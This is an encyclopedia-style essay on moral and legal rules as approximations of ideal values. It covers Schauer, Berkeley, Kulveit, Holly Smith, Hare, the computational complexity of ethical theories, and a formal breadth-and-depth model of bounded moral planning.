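# Moral and Legal Rules as Approximations of Ideal Values, and How Concrete Rules Break Down

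## What it means to call a rule an approximation of a value

Moral and legal rules are general instructions such as "do not lie", "keep your promises" or "no driving under sixteen". Many philosophers, lawyers and economists defend such rules as approximations of values, like safety or human welfare, that people lack the knowledge, time or impartiality to apply directly. This defence explains why a driver should stop at a stop sign on an empty road, and why someone who has thought of a good reason to lie should usually tell the truth anyway. It also raises the question of why people should follow a rule when it departs from the value it approximates.

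### One rule and the value behind it

Suppose a legislature wants only responsible people to drive. A clerk cannot tell whether applicants are responsible by looking at them, so the legislature forbids anyone under sixteen to drive. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gives this example in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991). He uses the term "background justification" for the value or purpose that a rule's makers meant it to serve. The rule itself is a general instruction that requires a particular response when a few easily recognised facts are present. Here the fact is a person's date of birth, and the required response is not to drive.

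Unlike a command, which may concern a single event, a rule is general, and its generality makes it an approximation. An age limit, for example, bars careful fifteen-year-olds whom its purpose would admit (over-inclusion) and admits reckless forty-year-olds whom its purpose would bar (under-inclusion).

A background justification is usually one value among several. "Only responsible people should drive" presumably serves a deeper aim, fewer deaths on the road, and it competes with other concerns, such as a rural teenager's need to get to work. The ideal standard includes all of these. It is the full account of what makes acts or outcomes right or good, whether or not anyone can apply it. Schauer has a practical reason for separating one justification from the full set. An official who looks past the age limit and asks only whether the applicant is responsible still has a fairly narrow question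 to answer. If the official then considers the purpose behind requiring responsibility, and the purpose behind that, and so on, the official ends up trying to decide all things considered.

Instead of setting an age limit, the legislature could have told its clerks to license anyone responsible enough to drive. That would be an open standard, an instruction in evaluative terms whose content people settle only when they apply it. In Schauer's example, a police officer told to ticket everyone driving above fifty-five miles per hour only has to establish the speed, while one told to "ensure safe driving" has to work out for herself what safety requires. Age limits, open standards, habits and rough estimates are all decision guides, meaning anything a limited agent can use to choose.

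How people treat a rule matters as much as how they word it. Suppose a fifteen-year-old who has driven farm machinery for years passes every driving test but is below the age limit for a licence. A clerk who grants the licence is treating the limit as a rule of thumb, to be dropped whenever its background justification supports a different result. A clerk who refuses, and counts the limit itself as a reason for refusing, has entrenched it. For Schauer, only the clerk who refuses is deciding by rule, because being a rule is a status that a generalisation has when people decline to look past it to its justification. He adds that real practice falls along a continuum between these two approaches.

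### A test of what is right and a method for deciding

Calling a rule an approximation presupposes a difference between what makes an act right and how a person should choose what to do. A test of what is right gives the conditions an act must meet, whether or not anyone can tell in advance that it meets them, while a method for deciding is a procedure a person carries out.

The difference matters most to act-consequentialists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines their view as the claim that an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of good over bad, counting everyone, than any other act open to the agent on that occasion. On this view, a promise or a lie matters only through its effects.

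Nobody can trace all the consequences of each available act for every person for all time, so act-consequentialism would be hopeless as a method for making decisions. Most act-consequentialists do not propose it as one. Jeremy Bentham, one of the founders of utilitarianism, did not expect his calculus of pleasures and pains to be "strictly pursued previously to every moral judgment", and his successors John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick took a similar view. The encyclopedia draws a comparison with golf, where the laws of physics govern the flight of the ball but golfers do not calculate forces before a shot. Similarly, total return is the test of a good investment, but investors may do best by buying an index fund rather than trying to predict returns.

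Two other families of theory are relevant because many of their familiar demands look like rules that a consequentialist would want people to follow. On the most familiar accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), deontologists hold that some choices are wrong however good their effects. For example, on these accounts a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient for organs that would save five, or even to prevent several similar killings.

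Virtue ethicists start from character and ask what an honest, brave or kind person would notice, feel and do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), they resist defining a virtue as a trait that yields good consequences, or in terms of anything else supposedly more basic. Their view is therefore hard to reconcile with treating honesty as a useful shortcut.

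### The argument in premises

The approximation argument runs as follows.

1. The ideal standard is too demanding for people to apply directly.
2. A rule is cheaper to apply, and other people can more easily check whether someone has followed it.
3. Over many cases, people who follow the rule do better, by the ideal standard's own measure, than people who try to apply the ideal standard case by case.
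4. So people with limited knowledge, time and impartiality should use the rule.

Defenders of the rule justify it by the ideal standard's own measure, not by tradition or authority. They concede that a perfect judge would sometimes do better without the rule, but they compare the rule with the judgement that actual people would exercise in its place.

Brad Hooker's *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (2020) makes the fullest recent case that the ideal is too demanding. Hooker allows for uncertainty by using expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. An act with a 40 per cent chance of an outcome worth +5 and a 60 per cent chance of one worth −3 has an expected value of 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. To compare options this way, a person needs to know what they are, what outcomes each might have, and how good and how likely each outcome is. People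 often lack some of this information, and finding it can take more time and effort than it is worth. Hooker imagines someone choosing between two cheap bicycles for the ride to work. Months of research would mean walking an extra forty-five minutes each working day, which would outweigh the benefit of picking the better bicycle. People are also biased in their own favour and make mistakes when they hurry, so the case against everyday calculation looks strong. Formal models of limited reasoners can make it more precise by measuring both the resources that calculation uses and the accuracy that a shortcut gives up. A more philosophical objection is that a standard nobody can apply may not be a believable account of what anyone ought to do.

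The law shows most clearly that rules take little effort to apply and are easy to check. John Allenbach and Richard Zeckhauser, writing in *In Tribute* (Kendrick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2026), a collection in Schauer's memory, argue that the law's sharp categories fix an outcome and make the law predictable and workable for those who administer it. In morality, the corresponding benefit is trust. Hooker argues that if people knew their neighbours would steal or break promises whenever a biased calculation favoured it, they would put much of their effort into protecting themselves and little into cooperating. The argument about trust is less secure than the rest of the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) lists Hodgson, Hospers and Harsanyi among those who think trust would break down in a society where people decided by calculation, and Singer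 and Lewis among those who think it would not.

Sharp lines also have drawbacks. Allenbach and Zeckhauser point out that if the law punishes lies but not misleading truths, people will turn to misleading truths. And for any general term, however precise, a case can arise in which it is unsettled whether the term applies, a possibility known as open texture. The rule is then no longer easy to apply, because someone has to decide what it covers.

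The claim that rules do better over many cases is empirical and may be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* illustrates this with road signs. A yield sign leaves drivers to judge whether they need to stop, while a stop sign requires them to stop even when the road is clear. Each needless stop is a small loss. The stop sign is justified only because drivers judge badly and crashes can kill, and its defenders accept that they would give it up if drivers were reliably careful and accidents did only limited harm. The claim therefore depends on how poor people's judgement is and how much harm their mistakes do. The relevant evidence includes comparisons of simple rules with expert judgement, the losses from over- and under-inclusion, and above all how rules perform in situations their makers did not foresee, since a rule's good record covers only certain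 kinds of cases.

The step to the conclusion is the most disputed. A claim about a long run of cases supports a policy, but a person subject to the rule faces only one case. A legislature may be right to forbid all fifteen-year-olds to drive, and one of them may still be right to drive a bleeding parent to hospital. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called obeying a rule when one knows that breaking it would do more good "rule worship". Act-utilitarians, who take welfare as the good to maximise, accept rules of thumb, and the argument as it stands may justify nothing stronger. Rule-consequentialists reply by making the best rules themselves the test of right action, so the rules are no longer only a method.

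The argument does not require a consequentialist ideal, although most of its defenders have been consequentialists. Schauer imagines someone who believes that torture is wrong in itself, except when the victim is a torturer. That person might still support a ban on all torture, because officials trusted with the exception would misuse it and torture people whom the principle protects. The ban then approximates a principle that does not depend on consequences.

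### Berkeley's version

The Irish philosopher George Berkeley made most of this argument in *Passive Obedience* (second edition, 1712), where he set out to prove that subjects may never rebel against the supreme civil power. He reasoned that God wants the well-being of all people in all nations and ages, and that human action could serve that end in two ways. Each person could decide what to do on every occasion by considering the public good, or everyone could follow fixed laws that would promote general well-being if everyone observed them.

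Berkeley had two objections to letting each person judge what serves the public good. First, nobody can calculate the results of every action, and even if they could, it would take too long to be useful. Second, nobody could judge anyone else, because each man's measure of right would be his private opinion of the public good, "buried in his own breast". An observer could not tell whether a perjury was a crime, since the perjurer may have had his reasons. Berkeley therefore held that the good of mankind should guide the framing of the rules, but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule".

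Berkeley held that someone who keeps to the rule does no wrong even if he brings ruin on his family and country. He compared this to gravity, which does not stop acting when a prince on whose life a kingdom depends falls over a precipice. He applied this strictness only to prohibitions, reasoning that a person can refrain from any number of acts at once but cannot perform any number at once.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Berkeley "arguably the first rule-consequentialist". The label is contestable, because Berkeley thought a rule binds because God decreed it, and that its usefulness is how reason discovers the decree. Rickless (2016), in *The Nature, Grounds, and Limits of Berkeley’s Argument for Passive Obedience*, reports that scholars disagree over whether he was a rule-utilitarian, a natural-law theorist, an egoist or some mixture. Häyry (2012), in *Passive Obedience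 and Berkeley’s Moral Philosophy*, finds divine-command, natural-law and outcome-based elements side by side. The question affects how much of Berkeley's argument a secular reader can use. Without the decree, the reader is left with his warning that if people may break a rule whenever the public good seems to require it, they are back to judging case by case. That is a good reason to distrust exceptions in general, but a weaker one for a subject who is right about a particular exception.

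### Kulveit's "effective theories"

In *Deontology and virtue ethics as “effective theories” of consequentialist ethics*, Jan Kulveit (2022) borrows the idea of an effective theory from physics. Kulveit uses the term for an approximate model of a fuller theory. Such a model is usually simpler, includes only what matters to the problem at hand, and allows useful predictions when full knowledge is unavailable. Kulveit proposes that deontology and virtue ethics are effective theories of consequentialism for agents who are badly limited in their ability to foresee what their actions will do.

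The reasoning for deontology is close to Berkeley's. The consequences of a single act are hard to compute and to verify afterwards, and both are easier for a rule applied many times. People can therefore use rules to exclude classes of action that are likely to turn out badly, then choose among the rest. Kulveit says informally that if you break a sensible constraint such as "don't lie" because of a clever argument, you are probably "more confused and less smart than you think".

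The case for virtue ethics rests on delegation. A person's future selves will make most of that person's decisions, so an action affects both the world and the agent who will decide next, and the effect on the agent is often larger. Kulveit compares this to taking a car with a strange noise to a mechanic. The owner cannot specify the right repair, and even the goal "remove the noise" is unsafe, since a reckless mechanic could meet it by removing part of the brake. The owner does best to look for a mechanic with the right character.

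The comparison with physics is meant to show that a better theory need not displace a worse one. Quantum mechanics is more than a century old, yet scientists still simulate the motion of molecules with basically Newtonian methods, which offer the best available trade-off between accuracy, system size and computing time. Someone using a pocket calculator to work out how to aim a gun should also use Newtonian mechanics, and trying to start from quantum mechanics would fail badly. In this comparison, consequentialism corresponds to quantum mechanics, and rules such as "do not lie" correspond to Newtonian mechanics. On this reading, a bizarre thought experiment in which "do not lie" gives a terrible answer shows where the rule stops being valid, or suggests a correction for borderline cases, but does not refute the rule.

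Kulveit holds that direct calculation works when the options are few and the outcomes measurable, as when a paramedic chooses between casualties with different chances of survival. It goes wrong when people calculate within too small a frame, which the essay calls local consequentialism. They evaluate plans too shallowly, compare only a handful of the many possible actions, and tell a delegate what to do when they should be considering what sort of delegate to have. The essay's examples come from effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good. Some people alarmed by advances in machine learning suggested extreme measures, the kind Kulveit illustrates with sabotaging other people's work. After longer reflection that included the damage to cooperation and the likely responses of others, these measures looked like bad bets even by consequentialist standards.

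These examples illustrate the thesis but do not test it. When a rule and a calculation conflict, Kulveit infers that the calculation is probably wrong, but gives no independent count of how often it is. Kulveit also reports from personal experience that confused calculations do not feel confused to the person making them, and recalls being most prone to them when consequentialism felt like the only sensible theory. If this experience is typical, people cannot rely on their own confidence to decide when to set a rule aside.

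Physicists can explain some of their effective theories as limiting cases of stronger ones, so they can say roughly where Newton's laws stop working. Kulveit admits that even physics has no simple general account of which approximation to use when, that physicists rely on a good deal of unspoken judgement, and that ethics is much further behind. A person who accepts "do not lie" as an effective theory therefore has a reason to trust it in ordinary cases, but no theory for determining whether a particular case is ordinary.

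## Ideal standards that cannot be applied directly, and the guides that stand in for them

The approximation argument starts from the premise that people cannot apply the ideal standard directly, which can be true in two ways. A legislator may wrongly believe that a health care policy will lower medicine prices. She can still reason from "make medicine cheaper" to a vote, but she will vote for the wrong bill. Another legislator may have no idea what the policy will do to prices, so she cannot get from the same principle to a vote. The philosopher Holly Smith, in *Making Morality Work* (2018), calls false belief about such facts the problem of error and conscious ignorance of them the problem of uncertainty. She thinks the two problems need different remedies.

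Smith distinguishes two senses in which a person can use a principle. In the core sense, a person can use it if, wanting to follow it, she would derive from it an instruction to do something she believes she can do. The extended sense also requires her beliefs to be true, so that she can in fact do the thing and the principle does require it. Error removes only extended usability, while uncertainty removes both kinds because Smith's definition requires full belief. In an example of Smith's that Graham (2019) quotes in a review of *Making Morality Work*, someone who thinks it only fairly likely that opening a safe would carry out her job responsibilities cannot use a principle that requires her to carry them out.

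Smith finds four reasons in the literature for counting it against a moral theory that people cannot use it. Some philosophers think guiding action is part of what morality is, and some think it would be unjust if only the well informed could live a successful moral life. The other two reasons concern results, since a theory that nobody can use will neither raise social welfare nor bring about the pattern of actions that it ranks highest. The approximation argument rests mostly on the last reason, because its case for rules is that they are a way of getting closer to the ideal standard.

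### Three responses to an unusable theory

The pragmatic response is to change the theory until people can use it. Its supporters treat usability as one test of whether a moral theory is correct. Smith argues that human error would make every plausible theory fail this test, because people make mistakes about simple facts as well as complicated ones. A nurse who believes that a vial of poison holds medicine can try to follow even "do not poison anyone" and still break it. A more modest pragmatist might settle for whichever theory people can use most often and most successfully, but Rosenqvist explains in the review *Holly M. Smith, Making Morality Work* that it is then hard to find out which theory that is.

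The austere response is to leave the theory unchanged, on the grounds that if people cannot use the correct principle, "that is a defect in us, not a defect in the theory". An austere theorist can make this less harsh by adding principles of excuse, under which the nurse acts wrongly but deserves no blame, and everyone can still live a blameless life.

The hybrid response keeps the ideal standard as the account of right and wrong and adds a lower tier of decision guides for people who cannot apply it. Smith accepts this response only for uncertainty, although it seems to suit moral rules understood as approximations more generally. For error she takes the austere view. A mistaken person can still use the theory in the core sense and so make a decision that accords with her own values, which Smith counts as a kind of autonomy. Smith also doubts that people could identify the guides that would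 best make up for their mistakes. An uncertain person, however, cannot get from her principle to any decision, so she needs another guide.

This division fails to support the approximation argument in the very case where the argument needs it. Defenders of "do not lie" are mostly worried about someone who feels sure that a particular lie will do good. In Smith's scheme, she has the full belief that lets her apply the ideal standard directly, so she lies without consulting the lower tier. Directing her to the rule instead would require a hybrid response to error, which Smith rejects.

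Graham would adopt the austere approach throughout. He thinks it is a mistake to require full belief, and imagines a button that has a 50 per cent chance of producing more utility than doing nothing and a 50 per cent chance of changing nothing. Someone who comes to believe that she ought to maximise utility, and presses the button for that reason, has surely used the principle, although she does not know what the button will do. The example works, but it is unusually easy because pressing the button cannot turn out worse than doing nothing, and most hard choices under uncertainty lack an option like that.

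Rosenqvist suggests that usability might affect how good a moral theory is without affecting whether it is true, a position Smith passes over. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, is false but still interesting and useful. This is close to Kulveit's picture of rules as effective theories. Rosenqvist also questions the appeal to autonomy, because few people, even utilitarians, have values that match any moral theory, so a theory they cannot use may not stop them from acting on the values they have.

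### Why one guide is not enough

Many philosophers who accept a lower tier put a single guide in it, usually "maximise expected value". Smith (2022), in *Moral Decision Guides*, shows its appeal with a well-known case. Dr Jill's patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug B would partly cure him. One of drugs A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, and on her evidence each is equally likely to be the fatal one.

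| Treatment | Value if A is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50 | −100 | −25 |
| Drug B | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | −100 | 50 | −25 |
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Almost everyone agrees that Jill should prescribe B, even though she knows that B is not the best drug. The principle "do what is in fact best" cannot explain this by itself, and neither can some decision guides. Another guide on Smith's list, "do what is most likely to be objectively right", would have Jill choose between A and C, because B has no chance of being the best treatment. So the guides conflict, and someone has to rank them.

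The expected-value guide gives the right answer here because the case specifies probabilities and values. Smith's other example is Mayor Katya, who must cut the city's budget in the least damaging way and does not know whether cutting education or public transport would do less damage. Smith thinks relatively few people can maximise expected value, and Katya cannot if she is unable to put numbers on the damage. She might instead do what her predecessor did in similar circumstances. Smith therefore proposes a long ranked list of guides, with the ideal standard first, expected value second, and a guide that permits anything the agent can do last. The right choice for an uncertain person, in the sense of "right" that takes account of her beliefs, is whatever the highest-ranked guide she can use recommends. Smith does not claim to be able to write out the whole list.

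A guide must also fit the moral theory it is used to apply. Katya's predecessor cut the transport budget and won re-election. Copying him is therefore a sensible guide for a mayor who cares about her own career, but his re-election is no evidence that the cut did the city the least damage. A person who follows a guide without believing that it fits her moral theory is not applying that theory, even indirectly. Likewise, an ordinary rule may have a good record by some value other than the one it supposedly approximates.

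Smith and Graham also disagree about what kind of "ought" a guide gives. In the work Smith discusses, Graham holds that "Jill ought to use drug B" expresses the "ought" of good planning, the same one the devil would use in choosing a plague over an earthquake because it will cause more suffering. Smith replies that Jill ought to use B even if she does not care about acting morally, so the "ought" cannot depend on her goals. Graham's later version refers to the goals Jill ideally should have, but Smith answers that this ideal is then a moral one. If Smith is right, a doctor who gambles on drug A and happens to cure the patient has still gone wrong morally, and a person can have a moral complaint against someone who ignores a good guide.

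### What full information would not fix

Even a person who knew all the facts, and so faced neither error nor uncertainty about them, might have trouble applying the ideal standard, because the calculation could take too many steps. Computational complexity theory studies how the number of steps a calculation needs grows with the size of the problem. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial, such as n² or n³ for n options.

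Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, imagines a consequentialist with an oracle that reports, in a single step, how good the outcome of any act or plan would be. If she has n possible acts and may perform only one, she asks n questions and picks the act with the best outcome. The task gets harder when she can combine acts, because the value of a plan need not be the sum of the values of its parts, so she has to check every plan to be certain of finding the best one. Stenseke compares this to a salad bar where sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple taste good separately but revolting together. There are 2ⁿ − 1 ways to combine n items, so thirty items give 1,073,741,823 combinations, which would take about thirty-four years to taste at one a second. If the order of acts also matters, the number of plans grows in proportion to n factorial, and even four acts yield 64 plans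 instead of 15.

This result assumes that acts can interact in any way. If their values added up, she could just include every act with a positive value. Real choices fall between these extremes, and much of practical skill is probably knowing which interactions to ignore.

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, put several moral theories into one formal model, which specifies the effects of every action and assigns moral values to actions and facts. A plan passes the deontological test if none of its actions has a negative value. It passes the utilitarian test if its final state is at least as good as every other state the agent could have reached. It passes the do-no-harm test if any harm in the final state would still be there whichever of the plan's actions were deleted. The three tests give different results when a runaway trolley is heading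 for five people. Pulling a lever to divert it towards one person passes the first two tests but fails do-no-harm, since that person would have lived if the agent had done nothing. Pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley passes only the utilitarian test.

The tests differ enormously in how long they take to compute. Stenseke reports that Lindner and colleagues found that the time for the deontological test grows only in proportion to the size of the problem, while the harm-avoidance tests are co-NP-complete and the utilitarian test is PSPACE-complete. A polynomial-time method for either of these two kinds of test would overturn conjectures that most computer scientists accept. Most also believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than co-NP-complete ones.

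The deontological test is quick because the modellers have already entered a value of −1 for pushing someone off a bridge. The result leaves out the time they took to choose that value, so it does not show that rules take less time overall. Stenseke likewise argues that rules in general are fast to apply, provided someone has already gathered the knowledge that makes them reliable. The results also depend on how modellers formalise a theory. Stenseke and Balkenius note in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* that an earlier analysis by Reynolds found exponential worst-case complexity for both deontology and consequentialism.

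Stenseke and Balkenius also ran a small simulation that shows where the saving comes from. Their program repeatedly chose actions in ten situations, without knowing in advance what each action was worth, on a scale from −40 to +40. One version tried every action and then compared all the recorded values each time before acting. Another did the same search once per situation and stored the best action as a rule of the form "in situation X, do Y". Both ended up choosing the best actions, but the version with rules used a twentieth of the computing resources. Nothing in the simulation changed, so a stored rule could never go out of date.

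These findings give the first premise of the approximation argument only limited support, because they concern worst cases. Someone with four options has just fifteen combinations to check. For some problems, however, such as estimating probabilities in an arbitrary network of causes, even a guaranteed approximation is intractable. Stenseke infers that perfect moral machines are impossible, and proposes that any moral theory meant to guide people should set them problems they can solve. That is a pragmatic response in Smith's sense, and an austere theorist will reply that a limit on computing is another defect in us. *Bounded Morality* (2026) addresses the more general question of what makes some moral problems more demanding than others by modelling their breadth and depth.

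### Hare's two levels

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the British philosopher R. M. Hare divides moral thinking into an intuitive level, for quick decisions at the time, and a critical level, for slow work done beforehand. At the intuitive level, people act on fairly simple principles, such as "keep your promises", which their upbringing has made second nature. At the critical level, they choose those principles, and settle conflicts between them, by working out what would best satisfy the preferences of everyone affected. Hare describes two imaginary extremes. The "archangel" has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no bias, and needs only the critical level. The "prole", a name Hare took from George Orwell, has human weaknesses to an extreme degree and has to get his principles from other people. Real people are a mixture of the two.

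Hare's principles are harder to set aside than Smith's decision guides. Critical thinkers choose a principle for the good that comes of people accepting it, which includes feeling reluctant to break it. Hare wants a well-brought-up person to feel that reluctance even when she has what looks like an excellent reason to lie, because she is quite likely to be fooling herself. Hare's intuitive level is therefore meant for the confident liar, whom Smith's lower tier does not cover. Critical thinking still has final authority, but Hare thinks people should be wary of relying on it under pressure.

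Bernard Williams thought that Hare's view splits a person in two. His objection, developed in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), draws on Henry Sidgwick's suggestion that it might be best if only an enlightened few knew the utilitarian justification for ordinary morality and everyone else simply followed it. Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. In Hare's version, one person is both governor and governed. When she reflects, she regards her loyalty to a friend as a device for producing good results. The rest of the time she has to see her friend's trouble as a reason in itself, because loyalty that she experienced as a device would not be loyalty and would not work as well. Williams doubted that anyone can keep these attitudes apart. Real loyalty will also affect what she thinks when she reflects, and if she can set it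 aside whenever she does theory, it may not be very deep.

Hare's book already contains a reply. He says he does his own moral thinking at both levels, like a commander in battle who attends simultaneously to tactics, the aim of winning and the principles of war he learned in training. People seem to manage something similar in ordinary life. A doctor can know that kindness helps patients recover and still feel moved by the frightened person in front of her.

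The reply is convincing for rules that people openly treat as tools. A commander loses nothing by thinking of "concentrate your forces" as a means to victory, and a driver can think of a speed limit as a means to safety. The reply is less convincing for friendship and honesty. The doctor's case suggests that a feeling can survive her knowing what it is good for, but it does not show that the feeling would survive if she regularly asked whether it was still worth having. Hare's best response is probably to say that people should rarely ask this, which brings his view closer to ordinary morality and gives critical thinking a smaller role.

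### Who chooses the rules?

Smith's lower tier and Hare's intuitive level both depend on someone having chosen good guides. But if people are too ignorant, hurried and biased to judge cases, they may choose rules badly for the same reasons.

The legal philosopher Larry Alexander answers that the person who makes a rule and the person who follows it need not have the same weaknesses. Rule-makers may have expertise that people on the spot lack, and they can work in better conditions, with time to gather evidence and no personal stake in the outcome. A committee of pharmacologists can set a maximum dose more reliably than a tired doctor can. The same person may also judge better at one time than another, as when someone decides before a party how much to drink. This is a good answer to the general objection, because the argument for rules requires only that rule-makers be reliable enough for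 following their rules to work better than deciding case by case. Whether they are that reliable is an empirical question, and the relevant evidence includes studies of what happens when experts override statistical formulas.

Alexander's answer is less help to an individual choosing her own moral code, because she can choose at a calm moment but has no wiser self to consult. Smith's doubt also applies to her. To know which guide comes closest to the ideal standard, she would need to know a good deal about what that standard requires across many cases, which is the knowledge she was supposed to lack. Stenseke's arithmetic applies to codes as well as to plans. Thirty candidate rules make more than a billion possible codes, and she cannot safely judge the rules one at a time because they interact (a duty to keep secrets changes the effects of a duty of honesty). She can still notice that one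 code works better than another without finding the best one.

The same problem can recur endlessly in Smith's own theory. An uncertain person is supposed to follow the highest-ranked guide she can use, but she may also be uncertain about the ranking. Smith therefore adds "precepts" for ranking the guides, "maxims" for ranking the precepts, "counsels" for ranking the maxims, and so on. The person gets her guidance at the first level where she is no longer uncertain. Clarke-Doane (2021), in *From Non-Usability to Non-Factualism*, quotes Smith's admission that the theory gives no help to someone who is uncertain at every level, and her hope that only a "tiny minority" of deeper thinkers are in this position. Graham expects the opposite, because he thinks people become less certain as the questions become more abstract. This seems right, since few people have any view about how to rank precepts.

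Lin observes in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* that in daily life people stop deciding how to decide at some point, and the puzzle is what makes stopping rational. Clarke-Doane proposes that no further belief is needed. Moral sceptics, who are uncertain about every moral claim, go on deliberating and acting much like everyone else, which suggests that what to do is not a question of fact and that people can settle it by deciding. This explains how uncertain people manage to act, but not why one guide would be a better choice than another, which the approximation argument needs to explain.

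In common law countries, judges make rules while deciding particular disputes. Schauer argued in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) that this is a poor position from which to make rules, and Emily Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers*, largely agrees. The facts of the current dispute come to mind more easily than those of future disputes, so they become the baseline for the judge's estimates and shape how the judge sees the issue. The judge also wants a fair result for the parties. All of this makes the case look more typical than it is. A rule that works 99 per cent of the time can look broken to a judge who is dealing with the other 1 per cent, and people have more reason to sue when a rule has treated them badly.

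Sherwin thinks that common law habits partly correct these biases. A judge who has to look up precedents before changing a rule will usually find at least one earlier case in which the rule worked well. Searching for analogies has a similar effect. In one of her examples, a court must decide whether a cave belongs to the owner of the land above it or to the owner of its entrance, and looks to earlier cases that gave mineral deposits to the owner of the surface. Sherwin thinks this helps because the judge has now considered several underground disputes, not because the likeness between caves and minerals proves anything. She offers no data for this and shows only how these habits could correct the biases.

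Sherwin also acknowledges that a judge who sees that a precedent gives the wrong result, even allowing for the value of settled law, cannot rationally follow it, and so will follow it only out of habit and training. She extends the point to legal rules generally. It may be best in the long run if everyone followed them in every case, but a person who can see that a rule gives the wrong result has good reason to break it. Alexander calls this mismatch "the gap". The judge is in the same position as Williams's divided agent. The habits that protect judges from bias depend on judges not examining them too closely, and Sherwin suspects that a century of criticism has already weakened them.

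## Formal models of rules as shortened moral calculation

Stenseke's results measure how long a moral calculation takes, but not how much a person loses by cutting it short. Someone deciding whether to rely on a rule needs to know both. Kulveit's comparison with physics does not measure the loss either, but two recent models are meant to. Each specifies an ideal, some methods that take less effort, and a way to weigh what those methods save against what they lose. The ideal is the greatest total welfare in one model and an agreement among the people affected in the other.

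### Breadth, depth and regret

*Bounded Morality*, by Max Kanwal, Caryn Tran and Patrick Mineault, starts from a map of everyone a decision affects. Each party is a point on the map, and a line joins two parties when what happens to one can directly affect the other. At every moment the parties and their relations contribute to a welfare score, U. The value of a plan is the sum of these scores over all future moments, with later moments counting for less:

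M* = U₀ + γU₁ + γ²U₂ + γ³U₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, welfare ten steps ahead counts for about 35 per cent as much as welfare now. Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite, but it is also a moral assumption, because it makes welfare matter less just because it comes later. The ideal standard in this model is to choose the plan with the highest M*.

A limited planner has to simplify by limiting breadth and depth. Breadth, written b, is the number of parties plus the number of relations the planner tracks. Tracking four people who all affect one another takes a breadth of 10, because there are four people and six relations between them. The planner can reduce breadth by lumping people into groups, but must then treat everyone in a group alike. Depth, written H, is the number of steps ahead the planner traces.

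Breadth and depth draw on the same budget, B:

αb + βbHᵖ ≤ B

The first term is the computation needed to represent the situation, and the second is the computation needed to trace it forward. The constants α and β scale the two terms, and p, which is at least 1, sets how quickly the second term grows as one looks further ahead. With α = β = 1 and a budget of 120, the greatest possible depths are as follows.

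| Breadth | Greatest depth if p = 1 | Greatest depth if p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 3 |
| 20 | 5 | 2 |
| 30 | 3 | 1 |

When p = 1, doubling the breadth from 10 to 20 cuts the depth by more than half. Fifteen people who all affect one another have 105 relations, and counting both people and relations gives a breadth of 120. A planner who represents them all uses up the whole budget before looking one step ahead.

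Regret is the value of the best plan minus the value of the plan the limited planner picks, both measured by M*. Expected regret is the average regret over the situations the planner is likely to meet. In this model, moral progress means lower expected regret on the same budget, so a society could make moral progress without changing its values, by learning which details it can safely ignore. People with identical values can also disagree in this model, because one has used the budget on breadth and the other on depth.

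### An example from content moderation

The paper's worked example is an online network of two extremists, two moderates, and a "connector" through whom polarisation spreads from the extremists to the moderates. A moderator can sanction any of these users, once, at the start. A sanction immediately lowers a user's polarisation to 0.2 and cuts that user's influence on others to a tenth. It also creates resentment, which pushes polarisation back up and fades by only 5 per cent a step. Welfare falls as users become more polarised and as linked users disagree more, so every welfare score is negative and zero would be perfect.

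| Horizon | No sanctions | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the extremists and the connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.765 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −1.304 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| Infinite | −1.348 | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator with a horizon of 2 sanctions the connector as well as the extremists, because this quickly stops polarisation from spreading. But the connector is linked to everyone, so their resentment gradually affects the whole network. A moderator with a horizon of 10 foresees this and sanctions only the extremists, which is also the best of the three options over an infinite horizon. The short-sighted moderator's regret is about 0.322, which is a serious loss, but sanctioning all three users is still 0.393 better than doing nothing, a little over half of the improvement available.

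With the paper's parameters, the order of the two sanctions reverses only when the horizon reaches 7. A moderator who extends the horizon from 2 to 6 does three times as much tracing and still makes the same mistake. In this example, extra thought does not bring the moderator steadily closer to the ideal. This matters for the approximation argument because someone who thinks about a case a little harder than a rule requires may be no nearer to the right answer.

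Too little breadth produces the same loss. Suppose a moderator can see indefinitely far ahead but thinks of the extremists and the connector as a single group. She must sanction all three or none, so the best option is not available to her. Sanctioning all three is the better choice, and her regret is again about 0.322. More foresight would not help her, though it is what the short-sighted moderator needs, since he had the best option available and misjudged it.

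Grouping people is harmless if the groups are the right ones. A moderator who sorts people into three groups (extremists, connector and moderates) makes fewer distinctions than the full map contains but can still find the best option. An age limit for driving also sorts people, into two groups, and its regret comes from those it puts in the wrong one.

The model probably makes crude categories look better than they are. It assumes that a planner who has lumped people together can still forecast what each of them will do, and its cost formula covers only the simplified map. In practice, a moderator who saw no difference between extremists and connectors would probably also predict their behaviour badly, and so suffer both kinds of loss.

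### Rules as options removed in advance

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault represent a rule as a filter that the planner applies before comparing plans. Forbidden plans get a value of minus infinity, and the planner looks for the best of the remaining plans. This can greatly shorten the search, because the number of plans multiplies with every step. Four options at each of ten steps make 1,048,576 plans, and a rule that excludes two of the options at every step leaves 1,024. The cost formula above does not include this reduction, because Kanwal, Tran and Mineault kept the formula simple by leaving out the work of searching through plans.

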